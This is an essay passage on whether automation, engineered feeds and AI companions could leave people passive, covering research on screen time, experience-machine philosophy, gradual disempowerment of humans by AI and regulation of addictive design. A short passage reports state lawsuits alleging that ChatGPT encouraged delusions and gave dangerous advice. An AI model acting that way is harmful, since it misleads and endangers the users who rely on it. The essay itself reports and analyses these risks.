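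The best evidence on grades comes from a Chinese university. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues (2024) combined students' academic and mobile phone records, so they did not have to rely on what students remembered. The university assigned roommates at random, and students whose roommates spent a lot of time on apps spent more time on them too. The economists also used a second source of variation in app use, a policy change that reached students only through friends of friends.

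They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a student's app use lowers grades by about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about 64th place out of 100. It also lowers the student's first wages after university by an estimated 2.3%. Roommates' app use did harm too, partly through noise and partly because the habit spread, and its total effect was more than half as large as that of the student's own use. Location data from the phones showed that heavy users spent less time in study halls, missed more lectures and arrived late more often, which may explain their lower grades.

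This effect is much larger than any in the experiments on mood, and it comes from measured behaviour. But this is a single study of one university, and its estimates assume that the policy change affected students' grades only by changing how much they and their friends used apps. The location data suggest that the cause was lost study time rather than damage to the brain. That explanation is more hopeful, because students can catch up on missed lectures, but these students' grades and wages still suffered.

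### What television did

Television spread town by town, and otherwise similar towns sometimes got it years apart for reasons unrelated to their children. This gave researchers a natural experiment that smartphones have not provided.

Norwegian viewers had only one public channel until cable brought commercial television in the 1980s. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, 2019) compared children in municipalities that got cable earlier and later. Boys who grew up with more years of commercial television did worse on the army's ability tests for conscripts, and fewer of them finished high school. Girls were no less likely to finish. The harm seemed to come from light entertainment, and the estimated effect was greatest for boys from more educated families.

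*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008), found no such damage in an earlier period in America. Some American cities got television several years before others in the 1940s and 1950s, so Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the 1965 test scores of teenagers whose cities had television for more or less of their early childhood. Each extra year with television raised scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the study could rule out a harm of more than about 0.03. The estimated gains were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school.

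Both studies, though they seem to conflict, fit the idea that the effect of television depends on what it replaces. American television in 1955 helped children who heard little English at home learn the language. Game shows probably replaced a book or a conversation for a Norwegian boy with educated parents. The content also matters. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, found that children who could receive *Sesame Street* before starting school were less likely to fall behind once they got there.

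If the same holds for today's feeds, they would do the most harm to people who had something better to do. This complicates the argument about passive populations, which assumes that people will waste the time automation frees. It suggests that the harm depends less on hours of screen time than on whether schools, clubs and families still offer an alternative. AI-generated content could help or hinder learning, as the experiments with AI tutors and answer-giving chatbots showed.

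### The sceptics' case

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are the best-known critics of the claim that screens harm young people. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), they analysed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. The results of such an analysis can depend on which questions count as measures of wellbeing and which differences between families are adjusted for, so they ran it in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use was associated with lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing between teenagers. In one of the surveys, regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative link with wellbeing, and wearing glasses had a stronger one.

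An association of that size could easily come from small differences between heavier and lighter users of technology, rather than from harm caused by the technology. Orben and Przybylski, with Tobias Dienlin, also followed British teenagers from year to year and found that changes in social media use only weakly predicted later changes in life satisfaction, and that changes in satisfaction also predicted later use. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson goes further in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), putting the predictive value of social media time at "basically zero" once researchers take personality, family and school into account. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) interprets two recent large studies of young people the same way.

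Most surveys also rely on people's own estimates of their use, which are inaccurate. The hours that the PISA pupils reported for seven online activities added up to more than three times the total time online they reported elsewhere in the same survey, partly because they did several things at once. Random errors of this kind would make a real association look smaller than it is. But if unhappy people tend to overestimate how long they spend on their phones, the association could look too large.

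Expert reviews have not settled the question. In a chapter in Helliwell and colleagues, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three prominent reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports reached different conclusions, and less than 1% of their sources overlapped. Politicians who cite "the science" may therefore be relying on only the studies that one committee read.

The sceptics are right about the surveys, and the large experiments support them. The 2018 experiment found effects far smaller than the researchers would have estimated from correlations. In the 2020 data, the usual methods for analysing surveys erred in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting a benefit where the experiment found harm. The surveys' distinction between platforms is no more reliable. In the Mexican data, frequent Facebook users were happier, but in the American experiments people became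 happier when they left Facebook. Mexicans may use Facebook differently, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a platform is safe because its users are happy.

But the objections about reverse causation and poor memory do not apply to the experiments, since the researchers chose at random who would be paid to leave, and Meta's own records showed who stayed away. People who left felt slightly better. A small average can also hide a serious problem. If 5% of users lost one standard deviation of wellbeing and everyone else lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is about what the 2020 experiment found. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, who contribute the case for harm to the same volume, similarly argue that dangers such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail can ruin a teenager's life but have little to do with how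 many hours she spends online.

The evidence for such a badly affected minority is mixed. The 2018 experiment found that people who started out unhappier gained more from leaving Facebook, but the larger 2020 experiment found no clear difference in gains between happier and unhappier people, or between heavier and lighter users. Heavy users may also be worse off for reasons that a few weeks away would not remove.

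Harm to adults has at least as much experimental support as harm to teenagers, although much of the public debate is about children. Both deactivation experiments included only adults, and the effect of deactivating Facebook in 2020 was clearest in those over 35. A European study in the same collection as Haidt and Rausch's chapter found more harm to the young. It used differences in local internet speed to estimate the effect of internet use in 30 countries, and found a strong negative effect on people born since the late 1990s, almost none on the middle-aged and a slightly positive one on people over about 60. Both results could be true, because internet use includes much more than Facebook, such as video calls with grandchildren. Fast connections are also more common in cities, which may explain part of the European pattern.

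On ability, the sceptics' objections are weaker against the Chinese study, which measured phone use directly and found that it lowered grades substantially. But app use seems to have lowered grades by reducing the time students spent in lectures and study halls. A person with no job would have perhaps forty more hours a week, enough to watch as much as those students did and still study, though they would have no scheduled lectures to interrupt their phone use.

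## If people were content, would anything be wrong?

In the experiments, people who left Facebook felt slightly better, but companies might one day improve their products until heavy users feel as good as anyone else. Philosophers have argued for 50 years about whether such people would still be missing something, mostly through a thought experiment about an imaginary machine.

### Nozick's experience machine

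In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and feels that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, the user enters for life and forgets having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to help others.

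Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The story is an argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. A hedonist should think that nothing would be better for a person than the machine. Refusing the machine doesn't prove the hedonist wrong, because people can want things that do them no good. But if most people would give up a great deal of pleasure to live in the real world, the simplest explanation may be that contact with reality is part of a good life.

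Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's story to 79 students, and 84% chose reality. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the roughly 1,640 philosophers who answered the question in 2020 would stay out or leaned that way, and 13% would enter. But about a third of the students who refused gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which are a reason to stay out but not evidence that the machine would be bad for the person who enters it.

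### People who are already inside

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking American students to imagine that they had lived their whole life so far in a machine and could now unplug. Of those who were told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to real life, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. Only 13% wanted to return if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) defends the same view and points out that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, find meaning there.

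Summaries can make these results look more dramatic than they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gives only the 13% figure and leaves out the prison. Each version of the story had 24 participants, so the 13% was three people. Anyone who unplugged would also lose everyone they had ever known, which is a good reason to stay even for someone with no bias towards the familiar.

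A later survey suggests that the choice depends a great deal on what family and friends do. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42% of 140 Americans said they should accept a permanent place in a machine far more enjoyable than ordinary life. The figure was 68% in a second group of 101 people, who were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines. The students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else was there faced a similar choice, since each person who goes in gives the others less reason to stay out. People who had recently felt depressed were also more likely to accept, but this could be due to chance, because Weijers tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests.

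In an earlier attempt at a neutral story, Weijers described a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and has enjoyed that half far more. About 55% of students thought the machine would be better for Boris, but only 16% would have entered Nozick's. Rowland (2017) replied in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people might value reality but value pleasure more. When Rowland made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

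The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, but when asked to explain their answers, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris didn't have to give up any happiness for reality. Someone who gives reality the slightest weight will choose it when happiness is equal, so the answers don't show how much happiness people would give up for it. On the evidence from Boris, many would give up less than Nozick supposed.

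Unlike Nozick's machine, a feed doesn't provide bliss, and people watching a video don't believe they are in it. The objection to living in an illusion therefore hardly applies to ordinary entertainment, though it might apply to someone who believes a companion chatbot loves them. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) tested something closer to everyday entertainment, a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. But a hedonist could recommend the machine or the pill only because it is extremely pleasant, and people often feel drawn to feeds they don't much enjoy.

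### The case for engineered pleasure

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued for engineered happiness since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Wireheading interests him because direct brain stimulation, unlike most drugs, seems to keep its effect with repeated use. But he does not want everyone to wirehead. Contented wireheads would have little interest in raising children, so they would die out. A person in constant, uniform bliss would also lose the information that feelings provide about what is going well or badly.

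Pearce instead proposes "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but their worst moments would be better than the best moments of life today. They could still prefer a good conversation to a dull one, and would have a reason to seek it out. He also argues that unusually cheerful people tend to do more than others, and that low mood makes people passive. If so, the argument about passive populations rests on a false assumption that pleasure reduces effort.

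His point about repeated use needs some caution, since people can keep being drawn to something that no longer gives them pleasure. Pearce's proposal also has little in common with today's media, which occupy people's attention without raising their general level of happiness.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes mostly about reducing suffering, is more divided. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, he considers giving more weight to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain than to the parts that override them. On that view, a person's refusal to enter the machine might count for less than the happiness they would have had inside it. But Tomasik leans towards what people would want on reflection.

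Very few people like the idea of universal wireheading. Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers a rich life of projects and adventures as well as pleasure. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a machine that would give every sentient being a constant, heroin-like high and nothing else. 5.3% thought this a good future to aim for. Some of the others may have imagined being bored, which the machine would prevent, or been disgusted by the thought of a world of addicts. The result doesn't count against Pearce's gradients, which would leave people with things to do.

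### Three accounts of a good life

Suppose Ana, who is 30 and lives on a basic income, spends ten hours a day on AI-generated series, games and a companion chatbot. She enjoys them, sleeps well and doesn't want to change anything. A hedonist can criticise her life only by showing that she would enjoy a different life more.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This easily explains why the experience machine would be bad for most people, who want to live in the real world. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same view implies the machine would be good for the minority who want to enter it. Ana gets what she wants, so by this standard her life is going well.

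Many desire theorists count only what a person would want if they were fully informed. On this view, Ana's life goes well only if she would still choose it after learning, in vivid detail, what it is like to speak fluent Italian or play in a good band. That is hard to establish, because she can't learn what those things are like without years of practice, and by then her tastes would have changed.

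Objective-list theories hold that certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants them. The usual list includes knowledge, achievement and friendship, and Ana has little of each. This account fits the common feeling that her parents would be right to worry. Its defenders have to explain how something could be good for Ana if she doesn't care about it, and why their list is the right one. They would also have to say that many lives are already going badly. Someone who works in a dull job and watches television every evening may have little more knowledge or achievement than Ana does, so automation would have taken little from that person.

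Philosophers disagree about which account is right, and surveys about imaginary machines won't settle it. Another part of the argument about passive populations is that people like Ana would be less self-directed, which could be true even if their lives are going well.

### Choosing what to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants a drug but would rather not want it, while a willing addict is glad to want it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who acts on their strongest desire and has no view about which desires to have. The woman who begged her family to limit her use of the brain stimulator was an unwilling addict, and people who pay for time limits on their apps are in a milder version of her position.

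Ana could be a willing addict or a wanton, and she would look equally contented either way. If she is a willing addict, she has thought about how she spends her days and approves, so she is living by aims she endorses. If she is a wanton, she has never considered it, and although nothing is forcing her to live as she does, she is hardly directing her life. A survey of her satisfaction would not show which she is.

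Her approval would also mean less if the media had helped to produce it. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote about a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have, so their contentment may only show that they have given up. Ana's case is slightly different, because nobody is keeping her from studying. But if she has spent years on effortless entertainment, studying may appeal to her less than it once would have.

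John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both, and he called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed". Someone who never learned to enjoy difficult books, or has lost the habit, can't compare them fairly with a feed.

But everyone's tastes come from somewhere. Parents who make a child practise the violin also shape what the child will later enjoy, usually without asking the child's permission. The philosopher John Christman has proposed judging whether a desire is a person's own by whether they would reject it if they understood how they came to have it. Many people would be happy to learn that a strict teacher gave them their love of music, but fewer would be happy to learn that their taste in videos came from a system that tested thousands of clips to see which kept them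 up late. Some people wouldn't mind, though, and by Christman's test their taste is their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides autonomy into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (being free and able to act on them). Both depend on competence, the ability to understand, plan and control oneself. The evidence on competence is the most developed. One study found that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI model's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. On authenticity, one experiment found that people who wrote with a chatbot moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views.

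Only a small share of people seem to depend heavily on chatbots. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about a million people, based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figures for total use.

Competence would matter most to Ana if she changed her mind. Suppose that at 45 she wants to study botany, but can no longer concentrate on a textbook for an hour. Her years of contentment would have deprived her of a choice, even though she never regretted them at the time. The Chinese students who used their phones heavily seemed to lose study time more than ability, so she might well be able to catch up. But she would have to do it without the teachers, classmates and deadlines that a student of 20 has.

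Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes much further, arguing that nothing can compensate people for losing their autonomy, even if a superintelligent AI always decides in their interest. He compares such a future to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't make them. His main example is the claim by slaveholders in the American South that their slaves were happy. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The slaves only seemed happy, so the example can't show that autonomy matters more than real happiness.

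People already let doctors and navigation apps make decisions for them without becoming anyone's servant, because they can stop whenever they like. Krook's worry about lost skills is more convincing, because someone who has not made an important decision for 20 years may not be able to stop delegating.

### Games and a solved world

John Danaher defends a life of play in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. They could then try to stay useful by merging with machines, or give up on being useful and live for games. Danaher prefers games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it there with a club. Making a table by hand would also become a game once machines could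 make better tables.

Unlike people in Nozick's machine, Danaher's players know what they are doing, their skills and friendships are real, and they can show courage or fairness in how they play. *What Will We Do?* objects that nothing outside a game depends on its result. The same is true of climbing a mountain that others have climbed before, yet people admire climbers for the difficulty of what they do. Much paid work also makes no difference to anything its workers care about.

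This defence covers only part of what Ana does. Danaher himself has warned that automation could turn people from agents into passive recipients of benefits, and he values games because they demand effort and skill. A strategy game that takes months to master fits his description, but a feed of short videos does not, because it has no obstacles to overcome. Many commercial games are somewhere in between. A company that measures hours played may find that frequent small rewards keep people playing longer than real difficulty does.

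The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme future in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In his "solved world", technology is so advanced that human effort has no practical use, either at work or in private life. A drug could replace exercise. A machine could put a language straight into a person's brain, so nobody would need to study it. Robots might look after children better than their parents could. Some people now learn because they want to be able to do more, regardless of pay, and that reason to study would disappear too.

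Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks critics are too quick to dismiss, and adds rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could set goals that rule out shortcuts, such as running a distance rather than taking a taxi. They would also get purposes from other people and from traditions. If a bride wants her friend Ana to sing at the wedding, a machine can't do it in Ana's place. Purposes like Ana's depend on having friends who want things from you, so a solved world would be much worse for someone whose only company was a chatbot.

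Nobody can yet implant a knowledge of Italian directly in a person's brain, and people may live without jobs long before anyone can. Until then, people would still have many private uses for what they learn, even if it no longer helped them earn a wage.

### Political leverage without work

Ana's life also depends on somebody continuing to pay her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments and companies little by little, without any AI system seizing power. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other works without anyone intending it, because states need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, and so have reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably satisfied.

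If AI did most of the work, both would weaken. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies loses little when its citizens are badly educated. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which has sometimes brought down a government, but automated forces might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Young people in the Gulf and spouses without their own income have already learned how much a provider can change their lives.

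Basic income lets people buy things after their wages disappear, but it also makes them dependent on whoever pays it. Citizens now have some economic power over the state because they fund it. If they lived on the state's money instead, they would lose that power and the state would gain power over them. Payments from a few companies would create the same dependence, and people can't vote out a company's directors.

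Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer, but machines make more and more of the decisions and the economy serves human wishes less and less. In a more severe outcome, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become hard to afford. Entertainment might still be abundant, because computing would be cheap. People struggling to pay the rent could spend their time in virtual worlds full of AI characters, and might have little power to demand anything else.

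Pensioners don't fit this theory well. Few of them work, hardly any could fight, and many live mainly on state money. Yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut pensions, because older people vote in large numbers. A vote evidently gives people power even when nobody needs their labour. A supporter of the theory could answer that pensioners live among workers the state does need, who expect to draw a pension themselves one day.

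The evidence from oil states is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Countries that have strong courts, a free press and competitive elections before work is automated may therefore keep them. But AI might replace teachers, soldiers and civil servants, which oil never did in Norway.

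The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that small losses of autonomy could add up until they affect whole institutions, but calls such effects "highly speculative". Nobody has yet found a way to measure them.

### Entertainment television and voting

The evidence on whether entertainment affects politics is better. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across Italy, reaching some towns several years before others, mainly because of where the transmitters were. The channels showed films, quiz shows, soap operas and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compare towns that received the channels before 1985 with similar towns that got them later.

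When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one percentage point better in towns that had received his television channels early, and the difference lasted for five elections. It came mainly from people who had been small children or already elderly when the channels arrived, the two groups who watched the most television. The older viewers seem to have stayed loyal to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi.

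The children's case is closer to the fear about passive populations. As adults, those who grew up with the channels did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and were less civic-minded than people of the same age from other towns. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language and promises. A percentage point is a small effect, and voting for Berlusconi doesn't in itself show incompetence. But the programmes had no political content when these children watched them, so entertainment alone seems to have changed how some of them took part in politics decades later.

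Television also affected whether people voted. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow compared American towns that got television at different times. He estimated that its arrival explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. People switched to it from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, and came to know less about politics. The effect was largest in midterm congressional elections, which local newspapers covered closely and television mostly ignored.

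Social media may work differently from television, since people who left Facebook followed the news less. A feed can carry political news as well as entertainment. Television's effect on turnout depended on what people stopped reading, and a feed tuned to each person's tastes could show one user a lot of politics and another none.

### Whether free time makes people better citizens

One reply is that people with time and a secure income could take more part in public life. Many people now miss meetings because they are working or too tired. Stevenson points out that women who were shut out of paid work often found meaning in their relationships and communities. Older people, who have the most free time, are among the most reliable voters and volunteers.

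Secure money seems to increase voting mainly when people receive it early in life. Akee, Copeland, Holbein and Simeonova (2018) studied voting among the North Carolina families who received casino payments. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, but children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, which narrowed the voting gap with children from better-off families. The OpenResearch payments had little effect on adults' voting or political views (Broockman and colleagues, 2024). Neither result suggests that guaranteed money makes people politically passive.

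Free time without money can have the opposite effect. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had lost their job when the textile factory closed. The villagers had plenty of time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60%, while subscriptions to a more entertaining paper with the same politics fell by only 27%. The villagers were poor, anxious and often hungry, so a generous basic income might have prevented much of this. Still, people who lose both their work and their hopes don't necessarily turn to politics, even when they have good reason to.

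Civic life also depends on organisations. American incomes rose over recent decades while membership of unions, clubs and churches fell. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 but only 20 in 2020, and Stevenson notes that most of the decline came before the pandemic. People with free afternoons would need somewhere to go and someone to organise a meeting. Unions have traditionally done much of this for working people, but they would have no workplaces left to organise.

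Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity*, that accounts such as gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, and they often resist when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. Jedlička therefore expects mass movements and political upheaval before AI could quietly take over most of society's work. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would slow it. This is slightly unfair, since they do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would weaken it by using their growing wealth to win over governments and public opinion.

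Both accounts could be right about different generations. Workers who are losing their jobs are angry and often organised, and employers still need many of them, so conflict is most likely during the transition. People born after it would have no jobs to lose and would be unable to strike. They would still have the vote, if their parents had kept it, but they would have to learn how to use it from school, family and whatever they watched.

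## What could be done, and does it work?

People who want to prevent the outcome the argument predicts can try to make any of its premises false. Regulators who change feeds and games are trying to stop engineered media from taking up people's free time, or to make that time better spent. Economists have proposed ways to share income and work that would leave people less dependent or give them more reason to make an effort. Teachers could try to get more people to learn for the sake of learning. So far, governments have done the most about media, mainly for children.

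### European rules on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act already applies to feeds and makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling could push people into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok called the finding "categorically false".

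A further finding, on 6 November, concerns how TikTok ranks videos. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to recommend what users explicitly say they want and rely less on signals such as how long they watch. After analysing around 20,000 videos, the investigators concluded that TikTok's own remedies barely work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. TikTok can still challenge the findings, and it could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

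The Commission has also proposed two new laws. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, covers minors. Its main rules, listed in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), would ban children under 13 from social media, limit those aged 13 and 14 to an hour a day on an account that a parent manages, and end infinite scroll and night-time notifications for everyone under 18. AI companions would be off by default for minors. Platforms would have to check the age of everyone who opens an account, so the act would also affect adults' privacy, a complaint made by critics quoted in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026).

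The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would do more for adults. Companies would have to let everyone switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. The draft also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could then apply to a company that takes people's time without selling them anything. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the act, which would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

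An off switch helps only people who use it. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off shortened sessions and reduced daily viewing. But the researchers asked people to turn it off, and many viewers would never look for the setting. The Commission considered making companies disable such features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among people who answered its consultation and supported EU action, 58% wanted companies to ask before turning such features on. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the Commission's decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people came to resent the law.

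The Commission estimates that the whole act would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 a year for each person in the EU, so even the act's supporters do not expect it to greatly change how people spend their free time.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects that nobody can diagnose social media addiction and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause it. It adds that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The point about diagnosis is the weaker objection, because people can have a self-control problem without having a disorder, and most participants in the 2020 experiment chose to limit their own use. The point about books is stronger because a good novel also keeps people up late, and the draft's wording does not clearly separate a feature that improves an evening from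 one that only prolongs it. Regulators could tell the two apart with Allcott and colleagues' test of how a feature changes the limits people set for the next day.

### Bans and time limits for children

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, published its first measurements in July. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, but the share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it.

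Another study, by the University of Newcastle, followed 408 adolescents and also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15% to 19% of the adolescents used fake accounts and that others borrowed accounts from friends or family. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. Children tend to use social media more as they get older, so even a slight fall may be a small success.

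These results are better evidence about age checks than about life without social media. The American students who wished TikTok did not exist wanted everyone to leave together. A ban could in principle arrange that, but not while four in five children are still on social media. We also can't tell from Australia's figures whether children would turn to something else instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots, but most of them had gained no free time.

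The Australian government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable, since drinking-age laws can reduce drinking even though many teenagers break them. In September, Australia's parliament doubled the maximum fine for platforms to 99 million Australian dollars, so later measurements will be a fairer test of the ban.

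In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days, and in 2021 to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than seven billion hours of play. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

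The data did not separate children from adults, so a fall in heavy play among children could be hidden if most heavy players were adults. The study also does not cover the much stricter rule of 2021. Still, if a state with China's powers of surveillance produced no visible drop in heavy play, other governments should not expect one just from announcing a limit.

### Lawsuits in the United States

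American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over addiction challenge the product's design. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (both 2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but the cost could become serious if many other plaintiffs won similar cases.

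In October 2023, 33 states also jointly sued Meta, accusing it of designing features to hook children. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people.

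Lawsuits are a poor remedy for a contented, passive life because a plaintiff has to show an injury. Ana is content and sleeps well, so she would have no injury to show.

### Adults and the objection from paternalism

The argument is about adults with no job to go to, but most of these rules stop applying when people reach adulthood. The KIDS Act's protections would end at 18, when a young person who expects never to need a job is deciding whether to study. From then on, the main new protection against addictive features would be the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act. Protecting children could still help them as adults. If people form a taste for reading or music early, those who grow up with fewer feeds might have more things they would rather do at 30 than scroll.

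Governments hesitate to go further because adults are entitled to waste their own time. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never enough to justify coercing them. He exempted children from this rule, so a law that stopped Ana watching would treat her as a child. Officials also have no special knowledge of how other people should spend an evening. And a government that can restrict entertainment for being too absorbing could use the same power against a satirical show.

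The charge of paternalism is a strong objection to bans, but a weak one to tools that help people keep to their own plans, because someone who sets a limit for tomorrow is overruling only herself. Turning autoplay off by default falls between the two. People who are happy with their phone use could turn it back on with one tap, and the default would help some of those who want to cut down. There is also a non-paternalistic reason to regulate. If students stay on a platform only because everyone else is there, each user harms the others, and even Mill would have allowed the state to consider that harm.

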